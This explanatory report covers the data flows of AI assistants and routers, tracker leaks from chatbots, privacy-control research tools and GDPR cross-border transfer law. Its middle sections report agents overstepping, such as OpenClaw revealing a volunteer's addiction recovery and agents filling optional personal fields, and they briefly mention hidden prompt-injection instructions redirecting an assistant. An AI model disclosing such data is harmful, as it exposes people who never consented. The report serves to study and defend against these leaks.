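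The notices went to administrators, not to the employee who opens Excel or the client whose figures are in the spreadsheet. The employer, as the controller, has to inform both the employee and the client. If its privacy notice names Microsoft as the only AI supplier, it has to add Anthropic. If the notice refers to "providers of AI services", it may need no change. Either way, a client who makes an access request is entitled to Anthropic's name if Anthropic received their data.

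Apple would be stricter with an app that made the same change. Its reviewers want the app to specify who receives the data, so permission to send data to OpenAI would presumably not cover Anthropic, and the app would have to ask again.

### A router that chooses the host for each request

A router might not select a host for Ana's emails until she sends them. Before then, she can truthfully be told only the category of company that will receive them, or the names of all the companies that might. A list of 20 names would be accurate but not very useful if she had no idea which was likely.

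Once a request has been sent, the host is known, so a controller could not rely on the exception in the Austrian case just because it had chosen the recipient automatically. A controller that kept no record of the choice might argue that it could no longer identify the recipient, but the EDPB expects controllers to be able to retrieve recipients' names. A router therefore needs to log which host received each request, though the log does not need to contain the prompt.

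Ana can shorten the list before she sends anything. OpenRouter lets users exclude particular hosts, as well as any that may train on prompts, with separate training settings for free and paid models. Its "zero data retention" setting limits requests to hosts that do not routinely store the data. These controls help only if she knows about them, and they filter hosts by policy without showing her which one will receive her next request.

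Apple's rule is difficult to apply to this arrangement. An app developer could name OpenRouter as the recipient, but it is unclear from the rejection notices whether the app must also name the hosts. The developer must also confirm that third parties give the data the same or equal protection, which is hard to do if the router's settings allow hosts with very different retention periods.

ConductAtlas reports that OpenRouter disclaims responsibility for how model providers handle prompts after it passes them on. But if OpenRouter is the processor for a business user such as the bookkeeper, and the host is its sub-processor, Article 28(4) makes OpenRouter fully liable to her for any failure by the host to meet its data protection duties. OpenRouter could avoid this liability only if the host had a different role, such as a controller or a processor she had hired directly. She would need a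 contract that specifies the host's role.

AI developers sometimes use routers to test early releases under a code name, deliberately hiding which company receives the data. OpenRouter requires a separate agreement for these "stealth" models. A user may accept the risk for a harmless coding question, but a bookkeeper who sent a client's files could not meet the EDPB's standard, because she could not identify a company that received them. The exception for unknown recipients would not cover an access request either, since the router knows who they are.

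### An own-key setup

If Ana uses her own key and connects directly, she already knows the model provider's name because she opened the account and pays the bill. A tool maker that receives no prompts has no recipients of its own to disclose. Andain, for example, makes router software that users run themselves. Under its privacy policy, users supply their own credentials for each model provider, "whose terms you agree to separately", and Andain receives limited telemetry or support logs only if users choose to share them.

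This setup shows Ana the main recipient of her data more clearly than most privacy notices do. To find the other companies, she has to read the sub-processor list of each provider she has added a key for and follow any changes, a job an employer would give to an administrator. If the assistant switches providers when one is busy, it will send the same emails to a company she may have set up months ago and forgotten.

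Using her own key can also give her false confidence. If the program relays own-key requests through its own servers, as Raycast and Cursor do, the tool maker also receives her data, even though its name does not appear on the provider's bill. The tool maker then has to disclose its own role and suppliers. A message such as "using your Anthropic key" would be true but would omit the company that receives the prompt first.

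Under Apple's guideline, entering a provider's key does not clearly count as permission to share data. It shows that Ana wants to use the provider, but not that she knows the assistant will send her mailbox there. The guideline has no exception for apps in which users supply their own keys, so the safest course for a developer is to show her what the app will send and ask her permission before the first request.

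### A privacy scorecard for coding assistants

People who cannot read all these documents may prefer a score. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) compared five AI coding assistants using their legal terms, business contracts, technical documentation and outside evidence such as audits. Each assistant received 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 14 criteria. A legal expert and a data protection officer reviewed the criteria and set the weights of the three categories.

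| Category and weight | Criteria | Most each criterion can add to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards, 42.5% | Anonymised training data; role-based access; encryption; filtering of secrets; outside audits | 8.5 points |
| Data governance, 32.5% | Public data processing agreement; explicit consent to training; data residency; intellectual property; ways to exercise data rights | 6.5 points |
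| Transparency and control, 25% | Detailed opt-outs; telemetry; retention periods; public model documentation | 6.25 points |

Google Gemini came first with 89.25 out of 100, followed by Anthropic's Claude with 81.88, GitHub Copilot with 78.75, Amazon Q Developer with 72.38 and OpenAI's models with 68. Four of the five left it to users to keep passwords and other secrets out of their prompts. Business plans consistently offered better protection than consumer plans, so a single score for a company can mislead someone with a personal account.

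The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Role-based access, which lets an organisation decide which employees can see what, can add 8.5 points, while explicit consent to training can add only 6.5. That weighting may suit a software company, but Ana has no employees. Both experts also gave every criterion the highest mark for relevance, so their review did little to separate essential criteria from useful ones.

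The scores are also out of date. AL-Maamari used documents from mid-2025 and found that only Claude asked users to opt in to training. Anthropic reversed that default for consumers in September 2025. If Claude had full marks for consent, losing even one of the two consent points would cut its score by 3.25, to about 78.6. With the other scores unchanged, that would put it just behind GitHub Copilot.

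One person did the scoring, although AL-Maamari published the evidence so that others could check it. The study covered only documents and did not test whether the assistants' real traffic matched what the documents said. None of the 14 criteria covers naming recipients or announcing new ones, so an assistant could switch to a new model provider every month without losing points for it. The scorecard may capture some of this disclosure indirectly, because a public data processing agreement often includes a list of sub-processors.

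## What studies find leaving the device, and tools that ask first

The privacy scorecard for coding assistants relied on documents, which may omit some of the companies that receive data. Researchers can look for those companies by recording what an app sends over the network. A detailed recent study did this for nine chatbots, but it tested their websites and Android apps, not locally run assistants like Ana's.

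### Trackers in nine chatbots

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a September 2026 manuscript by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, examines ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. Most of the researchers work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid.

The researchers combined static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines an app's code without running it, which can reveal built-in tracking software. Dynamic analysis records what the app sends while someone uses it. The team ran its experiments in Spain in May 2026, using prompts about health, according to Rijo (2026) in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. The team varied the cookie choice, the account type (guest, free or paid) and whether the user shared the conversation.

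Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. The team counted 44 outside organisations, 34 of them in advertising or tracking. Contact alone may reveal little more than that someone uses a chatbot. But six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps also sent out something from the conversation itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, and Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, give the main examples:

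| Data | Which services sent it | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the conversation | Five websites, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | Nine trackers |
| Title of the conversation | The Grok, Gemini and Le Chat websites | Nine outside companies, including Meta and TikTok |
| Latest prompt and a screenshot | Grok's pages for shared conversations | Companies including Meta and TikTok |
| Text the user typed | Perplexity's Android app | Wingify, a testing service |

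A conversation's title can reveal as much as a prompt. In one example from the study, given in MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026), Grok titled a conversation "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms". *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a separate study of chatbot websites, found that many such leaks are unintentional. Trackers routinely collect the titles of the web pages people view, and chatbots often put a summary of the conversation in the page title.

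How much a link reveals depends on who can open it. Grok's conversation links are public by default, so a tracker that receives one could read the whole conversation. The IMDEA team planted test links inside Grok conversations, and the links received visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries. The visitors, whether people or programs, evidently followed the links from the conversations, but the test did not identify them. The researchers have no evidence that the trackers read any chats.

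The data often travelled with something that identified the user, such as a hashed email address, which is a code computed from the address. An advertising company that already has the address can compute the same code and match the two, so the hash can identify the user even though it looks anonymous.

### The effect of cookie choices and paid accounts

Rijo reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active after cookies were rejected. That figure doesn't measure how much conversation data still leaked, because a service can be active without receiving any. According to Cornelißen, trackers at four of the nine chatbots kept collecting data after a rejection.

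On Claude's website, if a user accepted all cookies, Anthropic's servers forwarded records of the user's activity to 11 advertising and analytics platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. Rejecting cookies stopped this, but Intercom, which supplies the customer-support chat, still received the user's email address and the conversation link, because Anthropic classes Intercom's cookies as necessary. LeakyLM, the team's project page with preliminary results from May 2026, reports that Intercom received the URL of the current page about every two minutes, even if the user never opened the support window.

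The Android apps had no cookie banner. According to MacSouverain, accepting the terms of use was enough to activate all the tracking. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs consent, as the GDPR defines it, to store or read information on a device unless the service strictly needs that information. A click that accepts a whole contract is weak evidence of that consent, for the same reasons as Ana's click on "Continue". Oliveira and colleagues identify conflicts with EU law but do not determine whether any particular company broke it.

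The team found no clear difference between free and paid accounts. In May, LeakyLM had reported that ChatGPT sent conversation titles and links to Google Analytics only for logged-in free users. Accounts of the September paper do not list ChatGPT among the services that sent titles. The results also differ on Grok. LeakyLM found that Google Analytics received links and titles whatever the user chose, but according to MacSouverain's account of the later paper, rejecting cookies on Grok's website stopped this traffic for a user's own conversations.

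The services or the test conditions may have changed between the tests. The team analysed each configuration only once, after pilot runs gave consistent results, and in only one country, so the results are best read as a snapshot. Perplexity had already stopped sending conversation links to Meta on 3 April 2026, three days after users filed a class action in the United States. In May, the AEPD asked that the EDPB discuss the research at a plenary meeting.

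Few of these figures apply to Ana. When her assistant calls the provider's API directly, it doesn't load a chatbot web page, so there is no page title or advertising cookie to pass on. But a desktop app that displays a provider's website in an embedded browser window could load the same trackers. Across the Android apps, such windows, rather than the apps' own code, accounted for 71% of the distinct internet endpoints contacted, and for Grok the figure was 98%.

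The study also shows that a measurement made on the user's device cannot capture where a server sends the data next. The researchers could not observe Anthropic's servers forwarding data to the 11 platforms, so they inferred it from a configuration file that the website loaded. If Ana's assistant used a router, a recording on her laptop would likewise show the emails going to the router but not which host received them next.

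### Checking an agent against a privacy policy

Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, built a monitor for locally run assistants. AudAgent compares what the assistant does with what a privacy policy allows:

1. Several language models read the policy separately. For each type of data, they extract when the company may collect it, what for, who else may receive it and how long the company may keep it. AudAgent combines their answers by majority vote.
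2. While the assistant works, a program on the device looks for sensitive data passing between the user, the assistant and outside services.
3. AudAgent checks each item it finds against the policy. This includes matching general terms with specific ones, such as "contact details" in a policy with an email address in a tool call.
4. A page in the user's browser shows the data flows as they happen and highlights possible violations. Users can add their own rules.

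In tests, many agents, including ones powered by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process US Social Security numbers through third-party tools. Many privacy policies lacked explicit safeguards for these numbers. AudAgent blocked the operations anyway, so in this case it went beyond enforcing the policies.

How well it protects other data depends on the policy's wording. LeakyLM found that chatbot policies use broad phrases such as "content you submit" and "business partners". An assistant could comply with a policy like that and still send the doctor's email to a company Ana has never heard of. Detection is another likely weakness. A program could easily miss Marta's remark about her treatment because, unlike a Social Security number, it has no fixed format.

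Zheng and colleagues assume the model provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the expected procedure but may look at whatever it receives. AudAgent can warn Ana if her assistant sends the provider something the policy does not cover, but it can't check from her laptop whether the provider deletes her prompts after 30 days.

### Why running OpenClaw at home does not make its data flows visible

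Ana may not know what her assistant sends, even though she controls the laptop it runs on. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, a review by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons. OpenClaw adds a lot of context to what she types, and add-on skills written by other people can influence which tools it uses. Something she wrote in one chat app may affect what the assistant does in another.

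The review lists insufficient auditing among OpenClaw's privacy problems. Ana can open the transcripts on her laptop, but by then the provider has received the emails. The review analyzes the software's design and does not measure how often these problems occur.

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich ran a small test of OpenClaw on 39 sequences of simulated office and household tasks (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026, *PrivacyFlow*). They found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, 67 of them on steps where OpenClaw completed the task. In one case, OpenClaw was asked to share a volunteer's details and told a food bank coordinator about the volunteer's recovery from addiction.

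A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed most of these failures. But the test counted only disclosures to people who should not have had the information. It did not count the model provider as a recipient, so the figures do not measure the total amount of sensitive data that left the computer.

Agents also disclose data that a task doesn't require. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tested five leading models on 300 tasks in 10 mock phone apps. The models' most persistent failure was filling in optional personal fields. If a form at Ana's clinic had an optional box for her employer's name, her assistant might fill it in just because it had the answer.

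### What OpenClaw users write about it

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what OpenClaw users care about. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026 and narrowed them to 73,093 first-person accounts. A language model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each one with the main value at stake and whether the user's experience had met it. The researchers used 21 values, 12 of them from a standard list in design research that includes privacy and informed consent.

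Posts about what the agent delivered most often described a value as met, while posts about supervising it mostly described a value as unmet. Users raised values more often than their mentions of each part of the system would predict when they discussed the conditions for running the agent, including what it cost, what it could reach, what it recorded and when it had to ask. The model itself did not show this pattern.

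Among posts about how well the agent did a task, 67.7% described the value as met, compared with 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People who report a risk are unlikely to describe a good experience, so the second figure doesn't mean that OpenClaw fails to protect nine users in ten.

The model's labels are also imperfect. Six people checked the labels on 400 posts and found the model at least 90% accurate on each type of label, but the researchers had used the same posts to develop the labelling scheme. Reddit users who write about OpenClaw may also differ from those who use it quietly. The study therefore shows what these people found worth discussing, but it cannot show how many users understood what data left their computers or gave informed consent.

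### GAAP: asking about each new recipient

Some researchers have built tools that control an assistant at the moment it is about to disclose something. Stanley and colleagues developed one called GAAP, short for Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy, which runs on the same machine as the assistant. Suppose Ana uses it to book an appointment at the clinic:

1. Ana asks for the appointment without typing any private details. She can refer to "my date of birth", but should not write the date itself, because GAAP treats everything in her prompt as public.
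2. The model writes a plan as a short program. The plan refers to the date of birth by name.
3. GAAP runs the plan on the laptop and takes the actual date from a private database. If the date is missing, GAAP asks Ana to supply or confirm it.
4. GAAP attaches a label to the date and keeps track of it as the plan copies the date or combines it with other data. Computer scientists call this information flow control.
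5. Before the assistant submits the booking, GAAP works out who would receive each piece of data. It relies on published descriptions of what each tool does.
6. GAAP checks whether Ana has already allowed or refused to let the clinic have her date of birth. If she has done neither, it pauses, asks her and saves the answer.
7. GAAP records the disclosure. If Ana later wants to forward the clinic's confirmation to her sister, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing her date of birth, and checks whether her sister may have it.

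GAAP makes these checks with fixed rules instead of using another language model. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page might therefore change the assistant's plan, but it would not change Ana's saved permissions. In the researchers' tests, GAAP blocked every attack aimed at disclosing private data, including attacks that succeeded against other systems. It also reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 10%.

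GAAP's guarantee depends on complete tool descriptions, because GAAP cannot ask the user about a recipient that a description leaves out. It protects only confidentiality, so an attacker might still get the assistant to book the wrong appointment. It is also built for assistants that use tools with defined functions. Coding agents often write and run their own commands, which makes their disclosures much harder to trace.

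GAAP can keep some data from the model provider. In the booking example, the provider needs to know that the plan uses a date of birth, but not the date itself. This works less well for Ana's original request, because a hosted model can't summarise 40 emails without reading them. GAAP lets a plan return results to the model and keeps tracking them, but its guarantee covers disclosures through tool calls. It would help stop the assistant from passing the doctor's email to someone else, but the provider would still receive the email.

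### Prompt fatigue and predicted permissions

GAAP reduces the number of questions Ana has to answer by storing her answers. Suppose her assistant sends her name, date of birth and phone number to the clinic ten times. A tool that asked about every item each time would ask her 30 questions, while GAAP would ask three. But she would still get many questions if her assistant dealt with many organisations, because each new recipient needs its own permissions.

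People who see too many permission requests tend to approve them without much thought, a problem known as prompt fatigue. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual permission methods on phones do not suit agents. Asking at installation is too early because nobody knows yet what data a future task will need, and asking each time defeats the purpose of handing over the task.

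They propose predicting the user's answer instead. They recruited 205 people online and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share in various situations. The researchers then built a system that combines the person's own earlier decisions, which a language model uses as examples, with the decisions of people with similar preferences.

The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only high-confidence predictions. For a user with no history, accuracy was 66.9%, and using decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%.

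Suppose Ana's assistant faced 20 of these decisions a day. It would get about three wrong at 85.1% accuracy and about one at 94.4%. The harm depends on whether the assistant wrongly withholds data or wrongly shares it. Refusing to give the clinic her phone number would be a nuisance, but giving her medical history to an airline could not be undone.

The accuracy figures are also based on people's own decisions, which may not be a good guide to what they want. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access, so a system could predict their answers accurately and still repeat their mistakes. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their real medical records, or less careful when in a hurry.

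A prediction would not count as Ana's GDPR consent to marketing emails, and neither would a box her assistant ticks on its own. For details the clinic needs to make the booking, such as her phone number, the prediction works as a security setting on her side.

Wu and colleagues designed the system to protect users from untrustworthy third-party tools. They assume that the assistant's own software is trustworthy and that the model makes mistakes but isn't malicious. They did not design the system to keep data from the model provider. If the prediction ran on a hosted model, the provider could also receive a record of what Ana considers private.

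### PrivacyFlow: act, block or ask

Staab and colleagues built PrivacyFlow to assess whether a disclosure is appropriate before involving the user. It draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, Marta can expect Ana, but not Ana's colleagues, to know about her treatment.

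Suppose Ana asks her assistant to tell a colleague that she can't come to a meeting on Thursday, and her calendar for that day says "oncology, 10 am". PrivacyFlow first rates how sensitive the data is, which determines how closely it examines the plan. It then considers:

- whether the message needs the detail at all
- what the colleague could infer from it, given what they already know
- whether the channel would reach other people, as a shared calendar or group email would

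PrivacyFlow removes any data the task does not need, then weighs the remaining risk against the value of completing the task. In this case it would probably tell the colleague that Ana was unavailable. It would block a plan that revealed the appointment for no good reason, and could ask Ana if it could not tell whether she wanted the colleague to know.

To test the system, the researchers created 986 simulated sequences with 5,873 tasks involving email, calendars, notes and social media. Each sensitive fact had a hidden list of people who were allowed to know it. Without PrivacyFlow, six language models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but completed 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences without a leak.

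The large difference comes mostly from repetition. A sequence has about six tasks, and one leak makes the whole sequence fail. If a model avoids leaks 89.5% of the time, and each task is independent, its chance of getting through six tasks is about 51%:

0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51

PrivacyFlow increased the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model, and the models kept most of their ability to complete tasks. Adding only an instruction to protect privacy changed the success rate on individual tasks by at most 3.2 points, and sometimes lowered it.

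These results come from an artificial test in which Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and other language models judged the outcomes. The researchers also added traps, such as sensitive details inside messages the agent had to forward, so failures may be more frequent than in everyday use. But they made sure an agent could complete every task without revealing anything it shouldn't. Real requests do not always allow that, and Ana's own judgement matters most when they don't.

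Staab and colleagues counted only information that reached other people, so they did not count sending a fact to the model provider as a failure. PrivacyFlow may even increase what the provider receives. To decide whether a colleague should learn about the oncology appointment, the model has to process the appointment details. If that model is hosted, the provider receives them even when the assistant withholds them from the colleague.

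### How often should an assistant ask?

The four tools put different amounts of work on the user, and none fully protects her data from the company that runs the model.

| Tool | How it decides | Main result | Protection from the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudAgent | Compares data flows with a privacy policy | Many agents did not refuse to handle Social Security numbers | Limited to data it detects and a rule or policy excludes |
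| GAAP | Asks once about each item and recipient | Blocked every attack tested; up to 10% fewer tasks completed | Possible for details the model does not need to read |
| Permission prediction | Predicts the user's answer | 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for confident predictions | None |
| PrivacyFlow | Acts, blocks or asks after weighing the risk | 22 to 55 points more sequences without a leak | None |

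Asking about every disclosure comes closest to the GDPR's idea of specific and informed consent. Ana sees what data the tool is about to send and who will receive it, which is far more than she learned from the sign-up page. But this only helps if she reads each request. After approving 29 that day without a problem, she may well approve the thirtieth without noticing that it contains Marta's email.

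Saving answers reduces the number of questions but makes each permission less specific. GAAP's permissions cover an item and a recipient, but not a purpose. If Ana lets the clinic have her phone number to confirm an appointment, the saved permission would also let the assistant enter it in the clinic's marketing form. Adding a purpose to each permission would fix this, but the assistant would have to ask more questions.

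PrivacyFlow asks the user only in uncertain cases, which seems the best compromise for everyday messages. Staab and colleagues found that asking the user could increase the number of authorised tasks completed, but the user had to make more decisions. The risk is that the system never asks about mistakes it makes confidently. For health data or a client's files, a fixed rule that always asks is safer, because these requests are rarer and an error does more harm.

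None of the tools asks Marta for permission. GAAP and permission prediction treat the user as the person who decides, even when the data is about someone else. PrivacyFlow takes into account whose information it is, so it might stop Ana's assistant from telling others about Marta's treatment, but it would not notify Marta.

For Ana's summary, the most useful time to ask would be just before the assistant's second call, when the emails are on the laptop but have not reached the provider. In one question, the assistant could name the provider, give the number of emails and point out that one is from a doctor. Ana could then leave that email out. The assistant would have to identify the doctor's email with software on the laptop, because asking the hosted model to find it would send it to the provider.

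## When sending a prompt counts as a cross-border transfer

Suppose Ana leaves the doctor's email in and lets the assistant make its second call. The email goes from a laptop in Madrid to a server in the United States. This probably isn't a cross-border transfer under the GDPR, because Ana sent the email for private purposes. If the bookkeeper from the earlier cases used the same program to send a client's records to the same server, that would be a transfer, and she would need a legal route for it.

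Chapter V of the GDPR sets conditions for sending personal data to a "third country", meaning any country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Without these conditions, a company could escape EU data protection law by moving the data abroad.

### The three criteria

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) fill the gap with three criteria. A disclosure is a transfer only if it meets all of them:

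1. The sender, or exporter, is a controller or processor, and the GDPR applies to the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data to a different controller or processor, the importer, or makes the data available to it.
3. The importer is in a third country, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

Making data available includes letting someone see it on a screen. If a support engineer at an Indian company logs in to a customer database in Frankfurt, the law treats the data as transferred to India, even though it is still stored on the German server.

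The guidelines contrast this with the case of George, an employee of a Polish company who opens its database from his laptop on a business trip abroad. George is part of the company, so nobody else has received the data and there is no transfer. But if an assistant on his laptop sent part of the database to a US model provider, that would be a transfer, even if George were at his desk in Warsaw.

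### Ana, the bookkeeper and the Irish subsidiary

According to the EDPB, people who disclose their own data are not exporters. In its example, Maria lives in Rome and orders a dress from a foreign website. She enters her name and address herself, so the shop collects the data directly from her and no transfer takes place. The same reasoning applies to anything Ana writes about herself in a prompt.

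Ana's mailbox is a harder case because Marta's email is not Ana's own data. If the household exemption takes Ana's private use of her mail outside the GDPR, she does not meet the first criterion, and there is again no exporter. If the mailbox also held messages from her customers, the exemption would not cover those, and she would be their exporter.

Ana therefore has no transfer contract to sign and no foreign law to assess, but she also loses the protection that Chapter V would have given her data at this step. A provider subject to the GDPR must still meet all its other duties under the regulation. The EDPB expects the provider to take account of the risks of foreign law when it secures the data, and generally to tell people that it processes their data outside the EU. The provider may even have to conclude that carrying out a particular operation there would be unlawful.

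The provider can become an exporter when it passes the data to another company. In a variant of the dress example, the foreign shop hires a processor outside the EEA to handle its orders, and the EDPB treats that disclosure as a transfer. So if Ana's provider is a controller under the GDPR and runs its models in an American cloud company's data centre, it makes a transfer to that company, even though both are in the United States.

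The bookkeeper meets all three criteria when she sends client files directly to a US provider. Even when she is only her client's processor, she is an exporter and has to make sure a valid transfer instrument is in place. Her client is also responsible and could be liable.

Many large US providers deal with European customers through a subsidiary, often in Ireland. When a customer contracts with that subsidiary, the customer discloses data to an EU company, which is not a transfer. The transfer occurs when the subsidiary passes the data to its US parent, since companies in the same group can be separate controllers or processors. The guidelines give the example of an Irish company that stores its employees' records in its foreign parent's database.

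Prompts may travel from the laptop to a US server without passing through Ireland. A regulator would probably still treat the Irish company as the exporter if it has the contract with the customer and arranged for its parent to receive the text.

| Sender | Recipient | Transfer? | Who needs a legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, for private use | US provider | No | Nobody at this step |
| Bookkeeper, for a client | US provider | Yes | The bookkeeper |
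| Ana or the bookkeeper | Irish subsidiary | No | Nobody at this step |
| Irish subsidiary | US parent | Yes | The subsidiary |
| US provider under the GDPR | US cloud company | Yes | The US provider |

A tool maker might also be an exporter. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a European Commission login page had sent a German resident's IP address to Meta in the United States. The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, ordered the Commission to pay him damages because the Commission had "created the conditions" for the transmission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025). The court dismissed his claim about another occasion, when he had directed his data to the US himself, according to SCL's *General Court orders Commission to pay damages to website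 visitor*.

An own-key setup is closer to the dismissed claim, because Ana chose the provider and pasted in the key. An assistant preset to call a US provider would look more like the login link, but for a transfer, its maker would also have to be a controller or processor for the prompts, which is doubtful if the maker never receives them. A tool maker in Berlin that relays prompts to the US is much more clearly making a transfer, since it sends them itself. *Bindl* may not be final. Appeals were pending in November 2025, when the Court of Justice let Meta join them on the Commission's side, according to *Meta joins EU data transfer appeals that could set precedent* (Tar, 2025).

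### When the GDPR applies to a foreign provider

The GDPR applies to a company with an office in the EU if the processing is connected with that office's activities. Under Article 3(2), it also applies to a company with no EU office if the processing relates to offering goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there.

To decide whether a website offers services to people in the EU, regulators look for signs that the company intended to serve them, such as a local language, a local currency or a mention of European customers. It is not enough that people in the EU can open the site. In the guidelines, the clothing site has to comply because it targets the EU market. A New York hotel that takes Maria's booking through its own website, without targeting Europeans, does not have to.

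A US model provider that lists Spain as a supported country and bills Ana in euros is like the clothing site. A hobbyist in Canada who rents out a spare graphics card through an English-language forum is more like the hotel. If Ana set her assistant to use the hobbyist's server, neither Chapter V nor the rest of the GDPR would protect her there. A router that adds small hosts around the world could send her prompts to such a server without her noticing.

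The wording of Article 3(2) may also leave a gap for Marta. It refers to services offered to the people whose data the company processes, but the provider offers its service to Ana, not to Marta. On a literal reading, a provider with no EU office would have GDPR duties towards Ana but not towards the people who write to her. Regulators would probably resist this reading because it would weaken protection for the people who had no say.

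A company covered by Article 3(2) generally has to appoint a representative in the EU. Regulators can contact the representative, but the appointment doesn't necessarily give them any assets from which to collect a fine.

### Legal routes for a transfer

The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The exporter then needs no further authorisation. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, so the bookkeeper has to check that her provider is on the framework's public list.

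If her provider is not on the list, she will usually use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission writes and the exporter and importer sign unchanged. The clauses bind the importer to European standards, and the people whose data it receives can enforce many of the terms themselves.

A contract does not bind a foreign government, so since the Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the exporter must carry out a transfer assessment to check whether the law and practice of the importer's country would let the importer keep its contractual promises. If not, the exporter must add safeguards that solve the problem or not send the data. Encryption is a common safeguard for backups, but it works poorly for prompts because a conventional hosted model has to process readable text. Removing names before sending the file is more useful, if the model can do the task without them.

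A bookkeeper working alone cannot realistically analyse US surveillance law, so she will probably rely on the provider's published assessment, even though the provider has an interest in its conclusion.

The Commission wrote the current clauses in 2021 for importers whose processing is not already subject to the GDPR. This leaves a gap, because a large provider that targets Europeans is often subject to it. In 2023 the EDPB noted that the Commission was developing another set of clauses for this situation. Corporate groups can also use binding corporate rules, an internal code that regulators approve. An Irish subsidiary could use these rules for transfers to its US parent.

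Article 49 permits some transfers without an adequacy decision or safeguards. One ground is explicit consent, after the exporter has told the person about the risks of sending data without either. This may look like the obvious solution for an assistant that can show a consent box, but it is unsuited to routine use for several reasons:

- A bookkeeper with 20 clients, each with 50 customers, would need a separate consent from all 1,000 customers, and would have to remove anyone who refused from the files.
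- The consent must relate to a particular transfer or set of transfers. If a router picks the host after the user presses "send", nobody can describe the destination and its risks in advance.
- If anyone withdraws consent, the transfers of their data must stop.
- Regulators read Article 49 as a list of exceptions, so a company should not use it as the standing basis for a regular flow of data.

Another Article 49 ground allows transfers that are necessary to perform a contract with the person. A travel agency in Madrid can use it to send Ana's name to the New York hotel she has booked. The bookkeeper could not easily use it to run every ledger through a US model, because she can keep her clients' books without the model. The GDPR's preamble also limits this ground to occasional transfers.

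### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

US companies join the framework by publicly promising to follow its privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is the main enforcer of those promises. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

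The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, adopted in 2023, is the third arrangement of its kind. The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, in cases brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. The court based both judgments on US intelligence agencies' access to European data and the lack of effective remedies for Europeans.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, brought the first challenge to the current framework. The General Court dismissed it in September 2025. Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025) explains that the court required US protection to be only substantially equivalent to the EU's, not identical. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled.

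*Case C-703/25 P* (2025), a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists Latombe's four grounds of appeal. Two concern the Data Protection Review Court, a US body that hears Europeans' complaints about intelligence agencies. Latombe disputes the court's independence and argues that it was improperly set up by an executive act rather than a statute. The other two concern bulk data collection without prior authorisation and the US president's power to add purposes for that collection in secret.

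The Court may never rule on these grounds. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, predicts in a discussion published by the Cross-Border Data Forum that the Court will find the appeal inadmissible because the framework affects Latombe no differently from millions of other people. Microsoft, which has a stake in the outcome, announced in *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows* (2026) that it has joined the case to support the Commission.

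### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging any misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. US law had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that restriction in 1935. On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled the 1935 decision and held that the president can remove commissioners at will.

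This matters in Europe because the adequacy decision relies on the old rule. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter of 31 July to the European Commission, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), pointed out that the adequacy decision expressly mentions the limits on removing commissioners. Under Article 45(2)(b) of the GDPR, the Commission must consider whether a country has an independent supervisory authority. Talus asked the Commission to assess closely whether the judgment affects the framework, but did not call for the framework's withdrawal.

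On the day of the judgment, Schrems's organisation noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and called for an orderly withdrawal in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). Ten days later, TACD (2026), a coalition of consumer groups, asked for revocation if the Commission finds that US oversight is not independent enough.

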